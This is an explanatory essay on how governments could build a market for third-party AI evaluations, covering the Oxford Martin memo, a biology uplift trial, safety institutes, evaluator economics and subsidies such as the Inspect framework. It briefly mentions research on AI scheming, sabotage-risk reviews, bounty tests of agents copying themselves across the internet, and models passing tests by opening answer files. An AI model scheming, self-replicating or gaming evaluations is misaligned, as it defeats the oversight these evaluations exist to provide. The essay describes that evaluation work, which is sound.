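# Government measures to create a market for AI evaluations: funding tools, assuming liability and requiring reports

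## AI evaluations, the organisations that make them, and the proposal for a market

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. It may measure what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold against misuse. Developers, meaning the companies that build the models, use the results when deciding whether a model is ready for release and what protections it needs. They write and run most of the tests themselves.

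Outside organisations do some AI evaluation, but there are few of them, and some researchers want governments to bring in more. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo published by the Oxford Martin School on 14 January 2025, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues propose a dozen measures for doing this, from publishing software to bearing evaluators' legal liability. They hope evaluation will eventually become a self-sustaining market overseen by government.

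The simplest AI evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that software can grade. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, distinguishes these automated tests from several harder kinds. In red-teaming, testers attack a model's safeguards. Agentic evaluations give the model tools and a long task. Propensity evaluations measure how likely the model is to behave in a certain way. Human uplift studies measure how much better a person does a task with the model's help than with, say, an internet search.

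### An example: novices in a biology laboratory

One uplift study shows what the work involves. Many biosecurity researchers worry that a chatbot could teach a beginner the laboratory skills needed to make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly split the participants into two groups. Both had internet access, but one could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other had AI tools blocked.

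The participants worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks served as a proxy for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

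Of the 77 people with AI, four (5.2%) completed the three core tasks. Of the 76 without it, five (6.6%) did.

Too few people in either group finished for the trial to establish that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and they calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In cell culture, where many more people succeeded, success rates were 69% with AI and 55% without, a gap just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These figures apply only to 2025, because much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the trial.

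### Developing, conducting and interpreting

Developing that evaluation meant choosing five tasks to represent making a virus, defining success in each, and deciding how to analyse the results. Hong and colleagues also pre-registered the trial, declaring its main outcome before the participants started. Conducting it meant running the sessions and grading the samples. Interpreting it meant working out what 5.2% against 6.6% implies about the risk, which took a good deal of statistics and still left room for disagreement.

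Different organisations can do these jobs, but the jobs overlap. Thurnherr and colleagues give two reasons. First, interpreting a result often requires knowing in detail how the test was built. Second, many tests depend on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. Good elicitation usually comes from trial and error on one particular model, so whoever develops such a test may need as much access to the model as whoever runs it.

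Developing evaluations is arguably the hardest of the three. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilots but still misjudged how hard their own tasks were. Yet official help has so far concentrated on running tests. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is written for outside evaluators and assumes that newcomers will begin with existing automated tests. It does not cover building new evaluations or interpreting results.

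### How an audit differs from an evaluation

An audit checks a developer's claims, controls or legal compliance against a stated standard. It may use evaluations as evidence, but it can also draw on internal records, interviews with staff and security arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the difference between audits and evaluations matters because of "abstraction error", which means drawing a conclusion about a whole company from a test of one part. For example, a developer may control its main public product well while running a riskier version internally that no outsider has examined. An accurate evaluation of the public product would then mislead anyone who treated it as an assessment of the whole company.

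Audits in this full sense barely exist for AI. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues could cite only early steps, such as the research organisation METR's review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They counted this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They argue for much more, and several of them work for organisations that do or promote such reviews.

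### Who does the work now

Developers do the largest share of AI evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then the measures that limit its risks. Outside assessors "complement and support" this work where the developer thinks it appropriate. Developers know their models best and have full access to them, but they have an interest in a reassuring result.

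Governments have set up their own testing bodies, generally known as AI safety institutes (AISIs), though the British one now has "security" in its name instead of "safety". The UK's AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, and that before the report it had shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. The US counterpart, long called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of these covered unreleased models. That month Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it models for testing before release, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. The British and American institutes jointly tested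 the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026, and AI Security Institute staff reported that it trailed the leading closed American models. Ten governments and blocs, including Kenya and the European Union, belong to the international network of these institutes.

Academics contribute benchmarks and research on methods. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both the developer and the government that design or run evaluations or audits. One example is Active Site, which was responsible for most of the biology trial.

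METR, a better-known example, concentrates on how well models work on their own over long tasks. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers took part in twelve of the evaluations but not in the other three, which tested models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families. METR accepts no payment for this work, although developers have given it access and free use of their models. By late 2026 METR had also moved beyond testing single models, assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and investigating a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents.

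Apollo Research, founded in Britain, specialises in studying scheming, by which it means an AI system covertly pursuing goals its makers did not intend. According to its *About Apollo*, the organisation ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. In January 2026 it announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter. One reason, according to Apollo Research (2026), was a "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations. It is also building a commercial product that monitors AI agents. METR, by contrast, takes no fees from the developers it examines.

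Developers mostly set the terms on which outside evaluators work. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, that contracts were confidential and individually negotiated, and that participation was voluntary. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

### The Oxford memo

Thurnherr and colleagues start from this dependence. A developer has a conflict of interest when it tests its own product, and an evaluator that depends on contracts from developers has a milder one. Governments could do all the evaluations themselves, but an AISI can lose its budget, and Thurnherr and colleagues do not want it to become a "single point of failure". Events in the United States have made that worry more concrete. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described how staff at the US centre, by then renamed the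 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) noted that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The first half of the memo describes four arrangements for deciding who should develop which evaluation. In one, an AISI develops the evaluation alone. This protects secrets, allows the use of classified information and ensures independence from developers, but it is expensive and does not help the field outside the AISI grow. In another, an AISI hires experts to develop a test jointly, which adds specialist knowledge but requires more coordination.

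Alternatively, third parties can work independently on grants. This builds up the field, lets several groups replicate one another's work and leaves room for experiments, though public bodies have less control over quality. The proposal allows for grants from AISIs, foundations or developers. Its summary of pros and cons treats AISI and developer grants alike, even though a developer's grant brings back some of the dependence that the arrangement ought to avoid. Finally, developers can write evaluations themselves, voluntarily or under a mandate. They have the expertise and can do it cheaply, but this option has the worst conflict of interest.

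To choose among the four, the authors offer what they call nine criteria, although they number only eight. Four concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary expertise is
- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgent it is
- how strong an incentive each candidate has to prevent the harm

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it requires
- what it costs to develop
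- what technical skill it takes
- how easily someone else can verify that the test works

The worked examples also weigh how uncertain the risk is.

The criteria are used in a two-step sorting process. The first step identifies the organisations capable of developing the evaluation. The second compares their speed, their efficiency and whether they are independent enough given the stakes. If the best-placed candidate's interests diverge from the public's, it matters whether a public body would notice that a test did not work.

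One of the memo's examples is close to the biology trial. Suppose a government wants an uplift study to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by explaining public information. Because the information is public, nobody needs a security clearance. The study needs experts in biology but little technical skill in AI, and it needs no special access unless the developer plans to release the model openly. The memo assumes that the study would be fairly cheap to develop. Many organisations therefore pass the first step. The second step favours several independent attempts, because the potential harm is very large and people disagree about how a model might contribute to it. The memo concludes that AISIs should fund several third parties, and perhaps also require developers to produce evaluations that others can verify.

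They reach the opposite conclusion about testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons. They would keep this work inside government because the test may need classified data and deep access to the model.

The trial by Hong and colleagues roughly supports the first answer, since an outside group developed and ran such a study. Its funders were Sentinel Bio and the developers' own Frontier Model Forum, each of which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The trial fits less well with the memo's assumptions about cost and access. Participants worked more than 20,000 paid hours in a fully equipped laboratory, and the study was still too small to settle its main question. The memo's criteria count mainly the cost of designing a study, but running one can be very expensive even when the design is cheap. The models also ran without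 their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, which suggests that the team had more access than an ordinary customer.

### The twelve measures

Knowing who should develop a test is of little use if too few organisations can do it, and without help, cost and legal risk may keep competent outsiders away. The second half of the memo therefore lists ways to bring in more organisations, reward quality and keep governments informed. The memo refers to twelve measures, which matches its list if assumed liability is counted separately from legal guidance, and pre-registration is counted together with reporting.

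| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Tools for developing and verifying evaluations | 1. Publish software such as Inspect, the UK institute's testing package. 2. Support research APIs, interfaces that give approved researchers deeper access to a model than customers get, along with technology that protects private data. 3. Build tools that check whether an evaluation works. 4. Give academics grants and computing power. |
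| Standards, best practices and clear expectations | 5. Help evaluators and researchers agree on good practice. 6. Standardise how they document evaluations and results. 7. Publish guidelines on which evaluations government expects. |
| Legal certainty and accreditation | 8. Explain in plain guidance what liability evaluators face. 9. Take on that liability in the short term. 10. Accredit evaluators, that is, formally recognise them as competent. |
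| Brokering between evaluators and developers | 11. Negotiate with developers on evaluators' behalf, for example over access to models. |
| Mandatory information sharing | 12. Require developers to report on their evaluations, with sensitive passages removed from the public version and a fuller one for government, and perhaps to pre-register them. |

Thurnherr and colleagues base their case for these measures on conflicts of interest and the experience of other industries. They present no data on what evaluators earn, what keeps newcomers out, or what any measure achieved where a government tried it. The measures are unevenly supported, and assumed liability, perhaps the boldest, gets only one sentence in the list and a footnote to a 2017 publication by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Thurnherr and colleagues do warn that overconfident official guidelines could discourage evaluators from trying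 other approaches, and that meetings on best practice could shut out newcomers if only established groups attend. Some of the fifteen authors worked at Apollo Research, the UK institute and other organisations with a stake in the field, so they have practical knowledge of it but also an interest in public support for it.

The memo is mainly about developing evaluations. It adapts a framework from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein and Gandhi, 2024), which examines nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out who should run evaluations and audits of advanced AI. Thurnherr and colleagues apply that reasoning to the earlier job of creating the evaluations. A grant or a software package may help an outside organisation write a good evaluation without giving it the right to run that evaluation on an unreleased model or publish the result. Several of the measures, particularly brokering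 and required reports, also cover running evaluations and reporting results, so how much each measure helps depends on whether a government wants to support development, running or reporting.

The proposal is also limited in time. The memo recommends that governments pay for specific projects and assume liability for the "next 2-4 years", and says that neither would probably be sustainable or desirable for long. It recommends that policymakers then concentrate on overseeing the main organisations and rewarding good work. Counted from publication, the period ends between January 2027 and January 2029. The memo's conclusion makes the change depend on a "more vibrant ecosystem" but doesn't explain how a government would recognise one.

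## Why a market for evaluations may not form unaided

Companies already buy a lot of outside testing that no government organises. For example, they hire penetration testers to attack their networks, and manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify their products. Anyone who wants governments to create a market for AI evaluations therefore has to explain why that market would not grow by itself.

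A market for AI evaluations may not form unaided because evaluators have high fixed costs and few buyers, the people who rely on evaluations cannot easily tell a good one from a bad one, and much of the benefit goes to the public, which does not pay. Thurnherr and colleagues mention parts of this case but do not develop them into an argument.

### A very small sector

Four industry groups wrote to California legislators that the AI auditing sector was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The groups were the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI safety standards, quotes the letter. The groups were opposing a related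 bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, so they had a reason to make auditors look unready. Their letter covered audits of AI in general, not only of the most advanced models.

Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred full-time staff to assess the safety of the most advanced AI. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so it was probably larger than METR and Apollo combined.

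The number of third-party evaluators has grown from a low base. In September 2023, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues knew of six, which they listed in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023). In December 2025, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets shared standards for third-party evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) names the eight, which include METR, RAND, Transluce and SecureBio. Neither list is complete. Apollo, for example, is on the first but did not help found the forum.

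The case for government intervention depends on whether something will keep the AI evaluation sector small, or its work poor, as demand grows. The sector's current size does not prove that the market has failed, because ten years ago evaluators had almost nothing to test.

### High fixed costs and few buyers

Running an existing test can be cheap. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs by AI agents, or less than $2 a run, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Running all of GAIA, a single benchmark, on one leading model can cost $2,829.

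A reliable answer costs more than these figures suggest. Another project described in the same article spent $22,000 testing different agent set-ups and found that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. Much of the difference came from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Saving money on computing can also produce a wrong result. Staff at the AI Security Institute ran leading models with large computing budgets on tasks from cybersecurity to healthcare, and concluded that tests with a fixed budget can understate what a model can do. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the cost of evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and promptly at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

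Computing power is only one of five things that drive the cost of an evaluation, according to Hugging Face's response to a US government agency's request for comments on AI accountability. The others are technical experts, experts in law and standards, people who understand where the system will operate, and the creation and labelling of data. An evaluator has to keep many of these people on staff even in months when it has no client, and it has to build its tests before it can sell them. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) warned, based on Apollo's experience with governments and developers, that both overestimate how many good evaluations exist and underestimate how long they take to develop.

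Developing tests is closer to a yearly cost for evaluators than a one-time investment. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A test that last year's models failed may be of little use for evaluating this year's.

There is little public information on what evaluations cost. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of the US agency's report on the public comments it received, cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group, another commenter, answered that this is modest compared with the cost of developing an AI system. Both can be right, because a developer that spends billions on models can easily afford an audit, while an evaluator with 20 staff has to fund the work before anyone pays for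 it.

There are two good replies to the premise about costs. One, which the FAR.AI talk also points out, is that running a model of any given ability soon gets much cheaper. This is of limited help to evaluators, because they are mostly interested in the newest abilities, which are the expensive ones. The better reply is that high fixed costs rarely prevent a market on their own. Airlines and chipmakers have enormous fixed costs and recover them from many sales. The expense is a serious obstacle for evaluators only if they have few customers to spread it over.

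Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, that Google DeepMind used some but did not name them, and that Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

Having so few buyers also makes it hard for evaluators to stay independent. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. To keep every client below 15%, an evaluator would need at least seven clients, even if all paid the same amount. Fewer than seven developers of the most advanced models may regularly buy evaluations. Evaluators could also serve other customers, such as companies that build products on these models, but those customers cannot give them access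 to unreleased models.

The main objection is that demand for evaluations is rising without government help. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* reports on a July 2025 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, on how market forces could support AI assurance. The term covers audits, red-teaming and similar checks. Companies might buy assurance to protect their reputation, win customers or reassure investors. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

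Neither example is very strong evidence of a market forming unaided. People working in assurance told the Ada Lovelace Institute that these incentives were not enough without regulation and, in particular, legal liability for AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promise under what *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls "mounting public and political pressure". Some new demand comes directly from the state. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring yearly audits of LLMs (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, 2026).

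Demand of this kind can also arrive before anyone is able to meet it. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objected that the Illinois statute describes "a profession that does not exist". In California, by contrast, the legislature had by July 2026 considered several bills that included independent audits and enacted none. The committee's analysis suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. Legislators hesitate to require audits while there are so few auditors, and potential auditors have little reason to invest until someone requires audits. This is perhaps the best argument for temporary help, since increasing either the supply of auditors or the demand for audits could cause the other to grow.

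### Readers who cannot judge quality

More evaluators and more buyers would still not guarantee good evaluations. The economist George Akerlof explained why in a 1970 paper on used cars, "The Market for 'Lemons'". Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars will not sell for that little, so they take their cars off the market. The average car still for sale is then worse, so buyers offer even less and more owners of good cars withdraw them.

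A market for evaluations could fail if buyers can't tell careful evaluations from careless ones. Suppose a careful evaluation costs $300,000 to produce and is worth $500,000 to someone who can trust it, while a careless one costs very little and is worth nothing. If half the evaluations on offer are careless and nobody can tell which, a buyer should pay at most $250,000. Careful evaluators would lose money at that price and leave the market.

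Evaluations are harder to judge than cars in one respect, because the new owner of a bad car soon finds out. An evaluation is closer to what economists call a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, as with some medical treatments. If a report concludes that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon, and no attack follows, the report may have been right, or it may have been wrong but nobody tried.

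Akerlof's model does not fit perfectly, though, because the developer usually buys an AI evaluation, while customers, investors, officials and the public rely on it. The developer knows its own model and can often tell whether the testers did a thorough job, but these readers cannot. The main problem is therefore that a careless report with a reassuring result may serve the developer better than a careful one.

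Gruetzemacher and colleagues extend this argument to a licensing system in which every model needs approval from an accredited evaluator. Evaluators with lower standards would attract more customers, because they ask for less and their approval counts just as much. The worst evaluators could end up with most of the market. Standards could fall without fraud, because an evaluator that loses business whenever it finds a risk may gradually look less hard, read unclear results favourably and emphasise minor problems. This was a prediction about a system that did not exist in 2023, and they offered no data from AI evaluations to support it. A commenter quoted by NTIA also worried that market incentives "likely tilt towards incentivizing lax audits".

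A careful developer can build a reputation for safety without government help by hiring an evaluator known to be strict, publishing the methods and inviting others to repeat the tests. Brundage and colleagues think audits would let careful developers stand out from competitors who make the same safety claims but spend less. They cite Underwriters Laboratories to show that companies will pay for certification when customers avoid products without it.

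But readers have to know which evaluators are strict. This is easier in product testing, where a certified kettle that catches fire damages the certifier's reputation. For the AI risks that worry governments most, failures are so rare that an evaluator's reputation may go untested for years. Readers also see little of the evaluators' work. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' reports on new models often leave out how outsiders tested the models, and sometimes who the outsiders were. Both problems make a good reputation hard to earn, though more openness would help.

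### Benefits that go to the public

If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. The developer pays for the evaluation and bears any delay it causes, but receives only a small part of the benefit, so left to itself it will probably buy less testing than the public would want. Evaluators will probably also invest too little in developing new methods, because once they publish a good one, competitors can use it for free.

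Some older evidence suggests that this affects which tests people build. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on a literature review and conversations with 16 experts from developers, evaluators, universities and civil society. It concludes that existing evaluations seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity rather than the public or regulators, and that people lacked incentives to develop evaluations that serve those two groups.

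An evaluation may benefit a developer by catching a fault before it becomes an expensive incident, helping to win a government contract or providing evidence in court. Developers also share an interest in avoiding disasters, because one company's accident can set back the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. However, because the whole industry benefits when disasters are avoided, each company has a reason to let the others pay for evaluations.

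The public benefit of evaluations justifies government action, but not necessarily the creation of a market. A government could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how much testing to buy, or it could do the testing itself. Liability works poorly for the largest risks, because no company can pay more than it owns, and government testing would depend on one institution's budget. These are reasons to want outside evaluators as well, but they apply mainly to catastrophic risks. The case for subsidising evaluators is much weaker where a paying customer bears the cost of a failure, such as a model giving a company wrong answers about its own accounts.

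### The entry condition

A simple inequality shows how costs and the number of buyers work together. Suppose an evaluator carries out *n* engagements a year. For each one it charges a price *p* and spends *c*. It also spends *F* a year on whatever it needs regardless of how many clients it has, such as permanent staff, secure offices and the development of new tests. Finally, there is a chance *q* each year that someone brings a successful legal claim against it, and such a claim costs *L*. The evaluator can stay in business if

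*n*(*p* − *c*) > *F* + *qL*

This is the entry condition. The left side is the evaluator's fees minus the cost of carrying out its engagements. The right side is its fixed cost plus its average yearly legal cost.

In an invented example, an evaluator charges $500,000 per engagement and spends $300,000 on it, leaving $200,000. Its fixed costs are $2 million a year and its expected legal costs are $400,000, so it has $2.4 million to cover and needs 12 engagements a year to break even. The table shows the effect of three kinds of help, applied one after another.

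| Change | Fixed and expected legal costs | Left over from each engagement | Engagements needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.4 million | $200,000 | 12 |
| Fixed cost falls to $1.2 million | $1.6 million | $200,000 | 8 |
| Cost per engagement also falls by $100,000 | $1.6 million | $300,000 | 6 (5.3, rounded up) |
| Expected legal cost also disappears | $1.2 million | $300,000 | 4 |

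The effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made, so the reductions of four engagements for lower fixed costs and two for each of the other changes hold only for this order. If the cost per engagement had fallen first, the requirement would have dropped from 12 to 8, the same drop as from the cut in fixed costs. If it had fallen last, the requirement would have dropped only from 6 to 4. The requirement is the sum of fixed and legal costs divided by what each engagement leaves over, so a better margin reduces it by less when that sum is already smaller.

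None of the three changes brings in another client. Suppose developers together buy 24 evaluations a year. That is enough for two evaluators if each needs 12, or six if each needs four. METR has produced fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023, or roughly four a year. The comparison is loose, since METR does them unpaid and has other work too, but it suggests that 12 paid engagements a year is a lot for a newcomer.

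The condition treats the price as fixed, but competition among subsidised evaluators might lower it and pass much of the subsidy on to developers. It also uses an average for legal costs. A 2% yearly chance of a $20 million claim has the same average cost as a 20% chance of a $2 million claim, but the larger claim would bankrupt a small organisation. Fear of such a claim could keep evaluators out of the market even when the average cost looks affordable. Finally, the condition leaves out income other than fees. Grants can sustain an evaluator that has no paying clients. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic, itself a developer, has called for government or pooled funding that would make evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

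### The accuracy condition

Once an evaluator is in business, it may find a problem that ought to delay a model's release. It can report the problem plainly or play it down.

An honest report carries a chance *r* of losing the client, whose future business is worth *V*. A lenient report carries a chance *d* that somebody detects the leniency, in which case the evaluator suffers a sanction *S*. The sanction might be a fine, the loss of accreditation, a lawsuit or a ruined name. Honesty pays if

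*dS* > *rV*

An evaluator has a financial incentive to report accurately only if the expected penalty for leniency exceeds the expected loss of business from honesty. In a hypothetical case, a lenient evaluator has a 5% chance of being caught and incurring a $4 million sanction, while an honest one has a 50% chance of losing a client worth $1 million in future business. Leniency then costs the evaluator $200,000 on average and honesty costs $500,000, so the lenient report is the better business decision by $300,000.

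This would reverse only if the chance of detection rose above 12.5%, the sanction rose above $10 million, or the chance of losing the client fell below 20%. Cheaper software and lower overheads change none of these figures. An evaluator that needs only four engagements to break even faces the same choice between $200,000 and $500,000 as one that needs 12.

Cheaper entry might even make leniency more attractive. A client is worth the profit from its future engagements. Suppose the $1 million represents five engagements that each bring in $200,000 of profit. If government support cuts the cost of each engagement by $100,000, the same client becomes worth $1.5 million, and the expected cost of honesty rises from $500,000 to $750,000. With more evaluators in the market, a dissatisfied client also has more alternatives. On the other hand, an evaluator with low overheads can better survive losing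 a client, and competitors may repeat its tests and expose its mistakes. It is not obvious which effects would be stronger. But cheaper entry does not by itself reward good work, and a government that wants accurate reports will need measures that act on detection, sanctions or the developer's power to take its business elsewhere.

The accuracy condition is cruder than the entry condition. It assumes that evaluators know when they are being lenient, although people who want to keep a client can talk themselves into a favourable reading. It also assumes that only leniency brings sanctions, but a court or regulator may punish an honest mistake. Evaluators who fear this may fill their reports with warnings or avoid the riskiest models.

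Most importantly, many evaluators care about more than money. Some people join organisations like METR because they worry about the risks, and would rather lose a client than mislead the public. With the numbers above, an evaluator would stay honest if, apart from any sanction, it regarded a misleading report as at least $300,000 worse than an honest one. Reputation can also keep evaluators honest if readers reward strictness. Refusing fees, as METR does, removes the threat of lost income, though a developer can still withhold access to its next model. These motives may explain much of the careful work done so far. They are a less certain foundation for the self-sustaining market that Thurnherr and colleagues hope for, because evaluation will also attract people who do it for the money once it becomes profitable.

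## Public funding for evaluation tools, grants and computing power

Governments can make it cheaper to become an evaluator by paying some of the costs. The five main ways of doing this differ in what the public money buys and in who bears the loss if the work fails.

| Form of subsidy | What the government pays for | Who bears the loss if the work fails | What changes for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
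| Free shared software | One tool that anybody may use | The government | Lower fixed costs |
| Grant | Staff and materials for a project, whatever it finds | Mostly the government | Lower fixed costs while the grant lasts |
| Computing credits | Processor time | The government for the computing, the evaluator for its staff's time | Cheaper development and cheaper test runs |
| Prize or bounty | A finished piece of work that meets published criteria | The entrant | Extra income, but only for winners and only afterwards |
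| Advance purchase commitment | An agreed number of evaluations that meet a specification, at an agreed price | The evaluator until it delivers, and the government if it specified the wrong thing | More paid engagements |

Only the purchase commitment brings in a customer. The hypothetical evaluator from the previous section charges $500,000 per engagement and needs 12 engagements a year to break even. A yearly grant of $800,000 towards its fixed costs would cut that to eight. If the government instead promised to buy four evaluations a year, the evaluator would also have to sell only eight more to break even. The promise would cost $2 million, but $1.2 million of that would cover the work on the four evaluations the government receives, and the government would pay nothing if the evaluator failed to deliver.

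### Inspect

The UK's AI Security Institute, usually shortened to AISI, released its evaluation software to the public in May 2024. AISI's *Inspect* is a framework for building and running tests of language models. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in small programs. The test would have four parts:

1. The **dataset** holds the tasks. Each entry contains a program to examine and the flaw that the model ought to find.
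2. The **solver** is the procedure for getting an answer. A simple solver sends the question once. A more elaborate one lets the model run the program, read the error messages and try again. Much of the elicitation happens here, so one dataset can give very different scores with different solvers.
3. The **scorer** grades the answer. It can look for an exact match, run a check or ask a second model to judge a written explanation.
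4. The **log** records the model's messages, its use of tools and its score on each task. A viewer lets people read through it afterwards.

The evaluator can then test another model by changing one setting.

Without such a framework, a newcomer would have to write its own code to connect to each developer's models, run the loop that lets an agent use tools, grade results and keep records. According to AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, teams that tested hacking skills often rewrote a lot of setup code for every new benchmark. Evaluators of agents also need a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, because their own machines run the commands that the model writes. The AI Security Institute offers a free toolkit for sandboxing too.

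Newcomers can also start with existing tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a free library of dozens of tests, which AISI built with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The library has since grown to more than 100 tests, according to the software description in Socket's *inspect-ai*. In June 2026 AISI added an "Engineering Playbook" on the methods it has developed to test the most advanced models.

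Beaumont (2025), the director of AISI, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics around the world were using Inspect and its companion tools, but gave no names or numbers. Transluce, Meridian, Arcadia and other outside organisations have written extensions for Inspect, which is better evidence of its use because they would be unlikely to extend software that nobody used.

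How much money Inspect saves a newcomer is hard to estimate. If it replaced two engineers who cost $200,000 each, the hypothetical evaluator would need 10 engagements a year instead of 12. An evaluator that mostly runs automated tests might save a larger share of its costs. Inspect would have saved almost nothing on the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, because laboratory work made up most of the trial's cost.

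### Checking whether a test works

A test can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. A model may fail a hacking task because someone left a file out of the sandbox, or pass it because the answer was in a file it could open. The score alone does not reveal either problem, so the evaluator has to read the transcript, which is the step-by-step record of what the model did. A large agentic evaluation produces far more text than a small team can read.

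Several tools help with reading transcripts. AISI lists Docent, from Transluce, which summarises, groups and searches them, and Inspect Scout, from Meridian, which analyses transcripts of Inspect evaluations. Beaumont also mentions statistical models that AISI introduced to check how reliable the grading is.

These tools are good at finding faults in how a test ran, but much less useful for deciding whether its tasks represent the danger in question. Hong and colleagues could not have learned from any transcript whether their five laboratory tasks were a good proxy for making a virus. Answering that question takes expert judgement or a comparison with another measure of the same ability.

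Poor measurement affects more than tests of dangerous abilities. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a World Privacy Forum report finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

Checking tools can also affect the accuracy condition, which the other subsidies mostly do not. A log records how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and when the test stopped, so an outsider can see from it when an evaluator made little effort. In the previous section's example, readable logs could plausibly raise the chance of catching a lenient evaluator from 5% to above 12.5%, the threshold beyond which an evaluator does better by being honest.

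This works only if someone other than the evaluator and its client can see the logs, which confidential contracts often prevent. The logs also don't include tests that the evaluator chose not to run.

### What Britain has paid for

AISI has paid outsiders to write evaluations. In late 2024 it offered a bounty for tests of whether AI agents could do risky things on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. Applicants first submitted a design, and those whose designs were accepted received £2,000 for computing. AISI expected to pay a further £3,000 to £15,000 for a finished task that met its criteria. These sums suit an individual or a small team working part-time, but would not support a permanent organisation.

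The bounty also covered scaffolds, which applicants had to submit as Inspect solvers. A common format makes scaffolds much easier to trade, because a buyer can run someone else's solver on tests it already has. AISI extended the deadline because more people were interested than it had expected.

AISI's *Grants* describes a larger scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research that includes new evaluations. The fund totalled £5 million, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The fund accepts universities and non-profits, which seems to rule out Apollo Research since it became a public benefit corporation. AISI pays monthly in arrears once grantees report on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases, so grantees need some money of their own to start.

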